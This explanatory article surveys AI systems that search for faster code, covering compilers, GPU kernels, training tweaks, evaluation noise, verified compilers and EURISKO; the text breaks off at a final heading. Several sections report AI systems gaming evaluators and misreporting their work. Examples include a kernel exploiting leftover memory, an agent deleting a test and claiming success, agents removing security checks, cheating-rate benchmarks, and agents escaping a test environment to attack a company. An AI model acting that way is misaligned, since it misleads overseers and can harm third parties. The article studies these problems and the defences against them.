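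A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed new uses instead of further gains on the same kernel or scheduler. In Google's database Spanner, AlphaEvolve cut the amount of data written to storage for each request by 20%. It suggested compiler strategies that made software take up nearly 9% less storage. It also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Some of the largest gains were at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, ran its machine-learning models about four times as fast. The post doesn't report how well these companies had tuned their code beforehand, so the gains may reflect weaker baselines than Google's own.

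### Improving on GCC's output

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperCoder* that training a model for this kind of work helps a great deal. They collected 8,072 C programs submitted to programming contests and compiled them with GCC at -O3, its highest standard optimization level. The resulting assembly, the human-readable form of machine code, averaged 130 lines per program and often contained loops. The model receives the C program and GCC's assembly, and tries to write faster assembly.

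Wei and colleagues tried 23 existing models on 200 of the programs, and most made almost no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote assembly that compiled 81% of the time but passed all the tests for only 5% of the programs. DeepSeek-R1 used up its output on analysis and never produced a valid program. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4, was right on 51.5% of the programs and achieved an average speedup of 1.43 times. Assembly is rare in the text that models learn from. Mikek and colleagues report that it makes up 0.08% of one popular collection of code, compared with 13% for C and C++.

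The team then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on the other 7,872 programs. During training, each attempt earned a reward of zero if it failed any test, and a reward equal to its speed-up if it passed them all. The trained model, SuperCoder, reached an average speed-up of 1.46. It passed every test on 95.0% of the 200 programs, up from 61.4% before training. (The 95.0% is a share of programs, not of individual tests.)

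These averages count a failed or slower program as 1.00, because a user could keep GCC's version. On that basis, SuperCoder's correct programs must have averaged about 1.48 times GCC's speed, and Claude's about 1.83. SuperCoder's higher overall average came mostly from making fewer errors, since Claude failed almost half the time.

The tests ran an average of 96% of the lines in each program, but they couldn't prove that a rewrite was correct for every input. Wei and colleagues found that some of Claude's rewrites removed stack canaries, which are values that a compiler places in memory so that the program can detect an overflow, a common route for attackers. Like the age check in the toy program, a canary slows the program and doesn't change its output on ordinary inputs. GCC has an option to leave canaries out, so using it would give a fairer baseline for these rewrites. Wei and colleagues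 couldn't separate the effects of the different kinds of change.

SuperCoder still depends on the compiler. Given only the C program, without GCC's assembly to start from, it produced no code that compiled.

### Sharing the work with a compiler

Mikek and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, built a system called ACCLAIM in which a language model decides at each step whether to call part of the LLVM compiler or ask another model to rewrite the program as C source code, LLVM's intermediate representation or assembly. A separate model writes a script that generates test inputs of widely varying sizes, because a better algorithm may show no advantage on small ones.

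The models and the compiler sometimes build on each other's changes. In the bit-counting function, a model can also replace the inner loop with a single instruction that counts the 1s in a number. LLVM doesn't make that replacement itself, but once the model has, LLVM can rearrange the code to process several numbers at once.

A model can also apply an optimization that the compiler wrongly rejected. In one contest program, LLVM had left a multiplication by 7 in place. It has a rule for replacing this with a shift, to multiply by 8, followed by a subtraction, but it had wrongly estimated that the multiplication would be faster. The model made the replacement, and the program's speed-up rose from 1.06 to 1.16.

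On 100 contest programs, ACCLAIM's code ran on average 1.25 times as fast as Clang's highly optimized code (geometric mean), but the median program gained only 10%. One program, which finds a path through a grid, became 1,384 times as fast. It had been requesting memory separately for every row, among other inefficiencies. Without this program, the average would be about 1.16.

A simpler agent that rewrote only the C source code, with the same computing budget, averaged 1.18. ACCLAIM's lead over it therefore appears to depend on one program. Rewriting the source code also accounted for nearly all of ACCLAIM's gain, and the two lower levels added about 1% each. The sample probably favors large gains too, because Mikek and colleagues kept only problems whose fastest and slowest human solutions differed by at least 10%.

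### Kernels for AI chips

Most current work on using AI to write faster code focuses on kernels, because AI companies spend so much on running them. The usual test is KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford University released in early 2025. It has 250 problems, each a piece of PyTorch code that a model must replace with a faster kernel. Of these, 100 are single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, 100 are sequences of several operations, and 50 are complete AI models. The evaluator runs the new kernel and the PyTorch code on the same random inputs, compares their outputs and times both.

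KernelBench combines correctness and speed in one score:

fast_p = share of problems with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch

If a model solves 200 of the 250 problems correctly and its code runs faster than PyTorch's on 100 of those 200, its fast_0 is 80% and its fast_1 is 40%. When the benchmark came out, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the problems.

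By 2026 correctness was no longer the main obstacle for the best systems. Meta's KernelEvolve, which searches through a growing set of candidate kernels, produced correct ones for all 250 problems. Meta uses it in production to write kernels for its recommendation models on Nvidia, AMD and its own chips. The company reports that work that took weeks now takes hours. Speed is harder to judge because, as KernelBench-Verified showed, some high scores came from a weak baseline or from kernels that exploited flaws in the tests.

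*AsmEvo* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the assembly from a compiled kernel for an AMD chip and has Claude Opus 4.8 edit the parts where the chip spends most of its time waiting. It needs no source code, because the original kernel serves as the standard for correctness. For complicated kernels, it records a real call from a running program, including the contents of memory, and replays it on each new version. It times only the versions whose results match the original's.

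The speed-ups were smaller on kernels that experts or established tools had produced:

| Starting kernels | Number | Average speed-up | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, single operations | 15 | 1.56 | 3.88 |
| KernelBench, chained operations | 15 | 1.17 | 2.55 |
| Produced by the Triton compiler for the programs vLLM and SGLang | 4 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| From AITer, AMD's own kernel library | 4 | 1.09 | 1.31 |

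The 30 KernelBench kernels came from another AI agent, which used GPT-5 to refine each one for five rounds. All were faster than PyTorch, but the 1.56 and 1.17 mainly measure how much that agent had missed. Of the four kernels from AMD's own library, one gained 31% and the others 0.7%, 2.5% and 4.9%. Most of the team worked at AMD and so had a stake in these results, but the team also ran the real programs' tests with the new kernels in place.

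Useful edits were rare, with AsmEvo accepting 7 of about 138 attempts per KernelBench kernel, or 5.1%. Those 7 changes gave a combined speed-up of 1.35 times, or about 4% each. To avoid mistaking random variation for improvement, AsmEvo accepts a new version only if it beats the current best by at least 0.85 times the typical variation between timings. If timings vary by 2%, the search discards any real improvement smaller than 1.7%.

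### Do more attempts keep helping?

More attempts kept improving SuperCoder's results, but with diminishing returns. Its code averaged 1.46 times the speed of GCC's with one attempt per program and 1.93 times with the best of eight, so eight times as many attempts doubled the gain over GCC, from 46% to 93%. Claude Opus 4 was also still improving when Wei and colleagues stopped. It reached 1.68 after six rounds with feedback from earlier attempts, compared with 1.59 for the best of four independent attempts.

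When Mikek and colleagues let ACCLAIM call its rewriting models 18 times instead of 6, with the other settings unchanged, the average speed-up rose from 1.16 to 1.25. They conclude that the gains hadn't yet leveled off, but the program that became 1,384 times as fast is enough to explain a rise of that size. If the run with the smaller budget missed that improvement, the extra calls gained almost nothing on the other 99 programs. At the smaller budget, four rounds of revision gave an average speed-up of 1.19, while choosing the best of four samples without revision gave 1.11. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, generally found that independent samples were the more efficient use of computing.

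Novikov and colleagues plot AlphaEvolve's progress against the amount of computing used only for two mathematical problems, not for the kernel or the scheduler. Liu and colleagues report AsmEvo's final speed-ups after searches of up to 12 hours on four processors, but don't show when the gains occurred. Neither set of results shows whether a longer search would have improved the code much further.

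### Agents that tune the training of AI models

In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent changes how a small language model learns, so the evaluator has to train the model to test each change. The score for each five-minute experiment measures how well the trained model predicts text it hasn't seen, in bits per byte (lower is better).

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that AI companies have used for years. AutoML also runs experiments in a loop, but according to Fortune, it tends to choose changes at random or with evolutionary algorithms, while a language-model agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try.

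The best-known run, which produced 20 useful changes from 700 experiments, lasted about two days and used a 12-layer model. According to freeCodeCamp, the improvements added up when combined. They also worked on a 24-layer model. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% gain, or a little over half a percent per change.

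Shorter sessions kept a larger share of their changes. Garry's List shows one with 15 improvements from 83 experiments, or 18%, compared with 3% in the long run. The counts may not be comparable, because the long run's 20 are the changes that held up afterward, so the lower rate may not mean that improvements were running out. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, by anwarshamim01, gives the scores from two sessions that began at 0.9979. One reached 0.9773 after 89 experiments and the other 0.9697 after 126. The gain per experiment was about the same in both, so there is no sign of it shrinking at that length, although two separate sessions are too few to establish a trend.

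adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some changes that helped in one session failed to help in the next, and Karpathy called such results "fragile". The agent also judges hundreds of experiments on the same text, so some changes may score well only because they suit that text. The success on the larger model suggests that this isn't true of most of the 20 changes.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger experiment that shows more clearly where agents get stuck. The AI company Prime Intellect gave two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, about two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. Contestants can change the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the model after each step, and related settings such as the learning rate, but not the model or the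 data. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

Claude's best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. It had reached 3,100 steps in its first run and 3,040 in a later one, by which time human contestants had overtaken both Claude and the other agent. The two agents then adopted the new public methods, which brought Claude to its best result and the other agent to 2,950. Much of Claude's final version relied on optimizer techniques that one contestant had published, including one called Contra-Muon. In the first run, Claude found Contra-Muon only because the engineers restarted it after it had stopped working, and the new session checked the latest public entries.

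Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. They were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods. They rarely tried removing parts, although a round of removals and retuning late in the work saved about 20 steps. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or fixated on one method.

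These results come from models that were current in May 2026, and Prime Intellect describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. Still, the gains slowed until human contestants supplied new ideas. A model's knowledge of published work makes its early proposals much better than random edits, but it may run short of good proposals once it has tried the published ideas.

### A compiler written by agents

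SuperCoder could not write usable code without GCC's output. In February 2026, less than a year after SuperCoder's first results, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that 16 copies of Claude working in parallel had written a whole C compiler. Claude's C Compiler has about 100,000 lines of code, cost just under $20,000 to produce, and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

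Claude's compiler produces slow machine code. Even with all its optimizations on, the code is less efficient than GCC's with optimizations off. In Scott's tests on a different compiler, optimization made everyday programs about 3.3 times as fast. If GCC's optimizations give a similar speedup, programs compiled by Claude's compiler take more than three times as long to run as those compiled by GCC with optimizations on. The tests that guided the agents mainly checked whether programs compiled and ran correctly, so they did little to push the agents toward faster code.

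Progress slowed here too. Toward the end, Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's weaknesses but had limited success, and new features and bug fixes often broke parts that had worked.

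## Why is checking a change often harder than finding one?

A tool can propose a faster program by finding a single edit, but accepting that edit means trusting the program on inputs nobody has tried yet. Random mutation, solvers and language models have made edits much easier to generate, so what a search can achieve increasingly depends on the evaluator that checks them.

An evaluator can pass a program that gives wrong answers, record a run that was fast by chance as an improvement, or give a high score to a program that exploits a flaw in the test. Fixing one of these problems often does nothing to fix the others. For example, proving that a program is correct doesn't make its timings any less noisy.

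### What a passed test leaves open

Dividing whole numbers in C rounds toward zero, so −1 divided by 2 gives 0. Shifting a number's bits one place to the right is a faster way to halve it, and gives the same answer for every positive or even number. But shifting −1 gives −1 instead of 0. The faster version would pass a test suite that tried only 0, 7, 100 and −6, because none of these is a negative odd number.

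A computer can test a routine that takes one 32-bit number by trying every input. There are about 4.3 billion, so at a billion tests per second this takes about four seconds. If the routine took two such numbers, it would take 585 years.

A solver can check whether two versions of code are equivalent without trying the inputs one by one. It searches for any input that makes them give different answers. If a right shift replaces division by two, for example, the solver would return −1 or another negative odd number. If it proves that no such input exists, the two versions always agree. The optimizer Souper can also use facts from the surrounding code in its proof. If an earlier step has ruled out negative numbers, for instance, the shift is safe.

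Proof by solver works only on small pieces of code. Sasnauskas and colleagues put the limit at changes involving tens to hundreds of instructions. Souper also stops tracing a calculation when it reaches a value from memory, from another function or from arithmetic on fractional numbers. Wikipedia lists several C routines for counting the 1s in a binary number, and Souper can prove the first three equivalent. The fourth contains a loop, which Souper would have to write out round by round. The fifth looks up answers in a table in memory, which Souper can't model.

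Kernels for AI chips have all these features at once, and "the same answer" is harder to define for them. Computers round fractional numbers after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so an evaluator has to accept small differences, which may let some incorrect kernels pass.

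AsmEvo tests its edits to AMD kernels carefully. Fractional results must be close to the original kernel's, and whole-number data must match exactly. AsmEvo also places marked zones around each block of memory to detect writes outside it. Edits that pass separately may not work together, so AsmEvo combines them step by step and tests again after each step. Liu and colleagues call the resulting signal "non-hackable", but they acknowledge that the evidence covers only the inputs and settings tested.

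### Bug fixes that removed the feature

GenProg, the tool that repairs bugs by evolving edits, became well known for fixing 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. A fix counted if the program then passed its tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects.

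For 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed defects, none of the reported patches produced the right outputs on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program had ended normally, regardless of what it had printed.

That left 18 defects with at least one patch that passed. Of the 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a routine return early. If a feature crashes on one test input and no test checks what the feature is supposed to do, removing it makes every test pass. Some of GenProg's deletions also removed protective checks, which opened new security holes.

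Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete code or make a branch always go the same way. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. Evidently GenProg's evolutionary search had added nothing that these tests could measure.

Better tests didn't help GenProg find correct patches. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed its faulty patches and ran it again, it produced no patches at all. This was partly because its search included few correct patches. The edits available to a later repair tool included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches. The tests also gave the search little guidance. For most defects only one test failed, so a nearly correct patch scored no better than the original program.

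Test suites written for human programmers rely on some common sense. A programmer rarely fixes a crash by removing the feature, so few suites guard against it. Language models sometimes do this, even though they have been trained on enough code to avoid it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted.

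### Compilers that come with a proof

A full proof covers much more code than a solver can handle on its own. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step, so users don't have to trust the people who wrote the proof.

Most of the work on CompCert went into its proof. According to Xavier Leroy, who led the project, CompCert in 2009 consisted of about 42,000 lines written over roughly three person-years, with 14% of the lines in the compiler itself and 76% in the proof. In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at ordinary optimization. Adding optimizations would narrow that gap, but each needs its own proof, and Sasnauskas and colleagues considered verified compilers much harder to extend than conventional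 ones.

The effort produced CompCert, a compiler with very few errors. Yallop (2025), in *Verified compilation*, quotes a 2011 study that tested C compilers on random programs. All the other compilers had errors in their middle part, which does much of the optimizing. The researchers found none in that part of CompCert after about six years of processor time, though they did find errors in parts that the proof didn't cover.

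A compiler with such a proof can also produce correct copies of itself. The theorem holds for any source program, including the compiler's own source code, so the compiled copy behaves as that code requires and is also a correct compiler. The same argument applies to every later copy. CompCert can't do this because it compiles C but is written in another language. CakeML is a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, and its developers ran it on its own source code inside the proof system, which gave them a theorem about the resulting machine code.

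This protects against an attack that GCC's three-stage bootstrap would miss. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a secret change. Whenever it compiles a certain program, it inserts a back door, and whenever it compiles a compiler, it copies the change into the new compiler. The attacker can then restore the original source code, and nobody who reads it will find anything wrong. Stages 2 and 3 would still match, because both would contain the change.

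*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) proposes a compiler that compiles itself, searches huge numbers of alternative programs in parallel, and has a proof of correctness that still holds after every round. It would be a small, safe setting for studying how to control systems that improve themselves. Existing verified compilers search very little and make little use of parallel computing, so this would be a new kind of compiler. Chlipala presents it as a challenge for researchers.

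A proof covers only what its specification states. Suppose many companies send confidential code to one compiler on a shared server. Every translation could be correct while the time each one takes reveals something about another company's code. The compiler could also leak code through its choice of translation, since a program has many correct translations and an ordinary specification allows any of them. Chlipala would require each version of the compiler to use one fixed rule for choosing among them, based only on information that isn't secret.

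The theorem also does not cover speed, so a verified compiler could get slower with every round and still be provably correct. CakeML's feedback gain, k, from compiling itself is therefore about zero, as it was for GCC.

| Method | What a pass guarantees | Cost | Size of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Right answers on the inputs tried | Writing the tests, then usually seconds or minutes per candidate | Any |
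| Solver | Same answers on every input, given an accurate model of the instructions | Computer time: a first build with Souper often takes 5 to 25 times as long | Tens to hundreds of instructions, with few loops and little use of memory |
| Full proof | The program meets its specification on every input | Three person-years for CompCert in 2009 | Whole compilers |

Language models have begun to change the last row, because they can now write proofs. The proof checker rejects faulty proofs whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that produces them, even deliberately, can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted. A model could still prove the wrong theorem if people write a specification that leaves out something they care about.

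### How many runs does a half-percent gain take?

Even if a change is certainly correct, somebody has to find out whether it makes the program faster. The same program on the same machine takes a slightly different time on each run, because other programs interrupt it and the processor's temperature and clock speed change. Suppose this variation is 2%, measured as a standard deviation, and an edit makes the program 0.5% faster. If an engineer times each version n times and compares the averages, the uncertainty in the difference is

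2% × √(2/n)

With one run of each version, the uncertainty in the measured difference is 2.8%, more than five times the gain of 0.5%. It falls to 0.5% after 32 runs of each version and to 0.25% after 128. A common rule accepts a difference that is at least twice its uncertainty, so a measured gain of 0.5% would pass after 128 runs of each. An edit that does nothing would pass by luck about once in 44 tries.

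This rule would still miss half of real 0.5% gains, because the measured gain falls below 0.5% as often as above it. To catch four out of five, the engineer needs about 250 runs of each version. Catching 2% gains at the same rate takes only about 16 runs of each.

A search makes the problem worse because it tests so many edits. Suppose it tests 5,000, of which ten make the program 0.5% faster and the rest make no difference. Timing the original program thoroughly once halves the runs needed per edit to about 125. That still makes 625,000 runs, or about a week if each takes one second. The search would then accept about eight of the ten real improvements and about 114 edits that only seemed faster by chance, so only about one in 15 accepted edits would be a real improvement.

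Repeating the test on the 122 survivors, with another 125 runs each, adds only about 2% to the total testing time and leaves about six real improvements and two or three false ones. The runs have to be fresh because the search picked the survivors partly for their lucky timings, so the old timings are biased. This bias is large when a search times each edit only once. The fastest of 5,000 useless edits would then appear to be about 7% faster than the original.

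AsmEvo's acceptance rule takes less work to apply, but with this much variation it would reject a 0.5% gain. Twenty separate gains of that size would together make a program about 10% faster, and a search with this rule would miss all of them. Its progress would level off while those gains were still available.

Counting instructions, as Langdon did for GPengine, avoids most of the variation but would miss gains like BOLT's.

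### The user's name can change the result

More runs average out random variation but can't remove a bias that affects every run the same way. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) reports biases like this. When a program starts, the operating system places a block of settings, including the user's name and a list of folders, in the program's memory. A longer block moves the program's working data to different addresses, and some addresses suit the processor better than others. Two people with user names of different lengths can therefore get different timings from the same program on identical machines.

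The order in which the linker joins compiled files has a similar effect, because it decides where each routine sits in memory. Mytkowicz and colleagues compared GCC's two highest standard optimization levels, -O2 and -O3, on a set of benchmark programs. For some programs, -O3 looked faster or slower than -O2 depending only on the size of the settings block or the order of the files. They also surveyed 133 recent papers from leading conferences and found that none with experimental results dealt adequately with the problem.

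Curtsinger and Berger's *Stabilizer* (2013) found that changing only the order in which a program's files are linked could slow it by as much as 57%. To keep such layout effects from skewing measurements, they built a tool that repeatedly moves a program's code and data to new random positions while it runs, so each run samples many layouts instead of depending on one. They used it to test LLVM's optimization levels on a standard set of programs. Going from -O1 to -O2 brought a clear gain, but across the whole set, they couldn't distinguish the effect of going from -O2 to -O3 from random noise. Individual programs may still benefit from -O3, and compilers have changed since 2013.

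Searches for faster code are especially prone to this bias. An edit that adds or removes one instruction shifts the code after it, so an otherwise useless edit can speed up a program by moving a frequently run loop to a better position. The speed-up is real and will appear in all 128 runs, but the next edit may shift the loop back. The separate gains from dozens of edits therefore may not add up when a search combines them. To get a reliable total, the search has to randomize the layout or measure the final program against the original.

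### A kernel that passed without doing the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch operations. Within days, outside readers reran some of the kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than the code it was supposed to replace.

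Part of the cause was a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. It ran the PyTorch version to get the right answers, then ran the new kernel and compared the two results. The kernel could receive memory that still held the right answers. A kernel that left that memory unchanged would then return correct results after doing almost no work. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found this exploit and others, tightened the evaluator and revised its claims.

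Nobody had told the system to cheat, and it could do so without intending to. A search keeps whatever scores best. If one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test to show a 100-fold speed-up, and legitimate candidates gain 20%, the search will keep the one that exploits the flaw. A stronger search will find such flaws sooner.

Researchers have since closed many of the gaps in kernel benchmarks. Sakana's follow-up paper introduced a benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions, and it uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels before running them. METR dropped KernelBench problems whose answers hardly depended on the input, since a kernel could pass those by returning a fixed value. KernelBench-Verified uses hidden tests to guard against similar shortcuts. The hardware limits that Lin and colleagues calculated can also help catch faulty kernels. If a kernel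 appears to run faster than the chip can do the arithmetic, it is probably skipping some of it, unless it uses a method that needs less.

### How often do agents cheat?

Current agents differ enormously in how readily they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

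| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are large. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

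The tasks are much broader than code optimization. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates therefore don't show how often the same models would cheat on a kernel benchmark.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a long search. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of attempts and each attempt were independent, there would be a 55% chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance would be 98%. One undetected cheat can spoil the result if it gets the top score. So a model that is safe enough for single tasks may still need a strict evaluator when a search runs it thousands of times.

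Evaluations that weren't designed to test honesty have the same problem. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The most dramatic case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

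### Can checking become cheap as well?

When proposing changes gets faster but checking them doesn't, checking takes up a growing share of the total time. It already takes most of the time in autoresearch, with its five-minute training runs, and in Magpie, which has to compile and test every random edit.

Checking a change is sometimes easier than finding one. When a small function has tests that finish in milliseconds, the language model that writes the edits can take more time and computation than the tests. Checking is hardest when each trial is slow, the gains are small, or a mistake would do serious damage. It tends to get harder as a search goes on, because the large, easy gains come first and the smaller ones that remain take more runs to detect.

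There is some good evidence that AI can automate checking too. Solvers already check compilers without human help. Alive2, for example, compares code before and after LLVM optimizes it and looks for an input on which the two versions differ. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's own test suite in 2021 and found 47 new bugs. However, it follows loops for only a limited number of rounds and can miss errors beyond that. Language models can write tests as well as code, as ACCLAIM's input generator did. Hidden scoring needs little extra labor once somebody has written the tests, and AIDE2, an agent system that rewrites its own code, also relies on it.

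Researchers have also begun to detect cheating automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a benchmark of computing tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human readers or another language model, both of which make mistakes. The benchmark measures an agent's willingness to cheat, but it won't catch an agent using a shortcut that nobody planted.

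NIST, the US standards institute, has used an automated tool to search records of agents' work for cheating, such as looking up information about the solution. The tool reduced how much people had to read, but they still confirmed each case that NIST reported, and NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

Hidden tests also become less reliable as a search uses them to choose between candidates. Each choice reveals a little about the tests, so after thousands of choices the winner may do well on those particular tests without being better overall. Using a fresh set for the final decision solves this, but it requires writing more tests, which language models can help with.

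The results so far suggest that automated checking will go furthest where somebody can state precisely what a correct result is. One sentence is enough to do this for a sorting routine, but it is much harder to write a rule for deciding whether a research idea deserves a month of computing.

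## What happens when the improving program is itself improved?

Most of the tools described so far improve other programs but not themselves. A few systems also edit the code that finds the improvements. Judging such an edit takes a lot of computation, because the only way to learn whether a program has become better at improving code is to let it improve some and measure the result.

Researchers have tried improving the improving program itself since the late 1970s, with real gains. In 2026 one system, AIDE2, rewrote a simple research agent until it matched or beat an agent that engineers had spent two years developing. There is much weaker evidence that the improved agents are also better at making improvements. One comparison from 2025 suggests that they are, but the most direct test was inconclusive.

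### Rules of thumb about rules of thumb

The earliest well-known attempt, EURISKO, grew out of a program called AM (Automated Mathematician), which Douglas Lenat wrote as a doctoral project at Stanford University. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory (the mathematics of collections) and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM changed and combined concepts to arrive at numbers, arithmetic and primes. After about 200 discoveries, however, the share of new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

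AM had moved from sets to numbers, but its heuristics were still about sets. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, blame AM's limits on its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 to fix this. It stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so its heuristics could also work on heuristics.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program of that name edited one of its own heuristics. One heuristic was to generalize any operation that had often succeeded. Another, H12, had often succeeded, so EURISKO tried to generalize it. H12 applied only when several conditions all held, and EURISKO replaced the "and" between them with "or". The new version passed its first relevance check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each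 of which would have prevented the mistake. After trials it kept two, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, so the failed edit changed how the program would make later edits.

### A fleet of 96 ships

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 settings and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then simulated about 10,000 battles between its own designs, using 1,300 hours of computer time. After each battle it compared the two fleets and turned the differences into design rules that guided the next changes.

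Most human players built about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO built 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In its first battle at the 1981 US championship, it lost 50 ships, but its opponent lost 19 and had one left. Later opponents gave up almost at once. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a new fleet, helped by general design rules it had learned in 1981. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then threatened to end the tournament if EURISKO won a third time, so it didn't enter again.

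Much of what EURISKO had learned was about flaws in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, so the ship could still fight at full strength.

Lenat reviewed EURISKO's results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarding good ones. This came to about a hundred reviews over 1,300 hours. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone.

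### Where EURISKO got stuck

According to Lenat, AM declined because its concepts grew too long to edit usefully. AM stored each concept as a program in the language Lisp, at first only a line or two long. A simple change to a program that short often gives another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. As AM built on its discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same kinds of change mostly produced nonsense.

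Heuristics had this problem from the start, because some contained more than a page of code. For about five years, editing them almost always produced useless rules. Lenat then divided each heuristic into dozens of labeled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and simple edits began to work again. But new discoveries didn't always fit this format either, so EURISKO needed about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found.

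By 1983 Lenat considered the method a success, but the results varied greatly by subject. In mathematics, EURISKO produced about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours of running, of which 200 were interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its own search, but this always caused bugs. It occasionally made small improvements to its other code, such as substituting a faster test for equality.

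One of EURISKO's new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that when another rule made a valuable discovery, this heuristic falsely added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to put a small part of the program where they couldn't change it.

EURISKO also needed a great deal of hand-entered knowledge for each new subject. Frustration with this work led Lenat to Cyc, a long project to write down everyday knowledge for computers. EURISKO's record therefore ends with Lenat's move to another project and includes no measured plateau.

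Few people have independently checked EURISKO's results. In the 1980s Ken Haase at MIT wrote Cyrano, a new version of EURISKO that could derive numbers from operations on sets, as AM had. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase points out that AM's early promise had not held up, since no automated super-mathematicians had followed it. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results and that Lenat had never released the code, but it overlooks Cyrano. The code has since been found in an archive of old Stanford files, as *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes, and in 2024 a programmer showed it running again. Confirming the Traveller result would also require runs with and without a person removing bad rules every morning.

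### Change nothing without a proof

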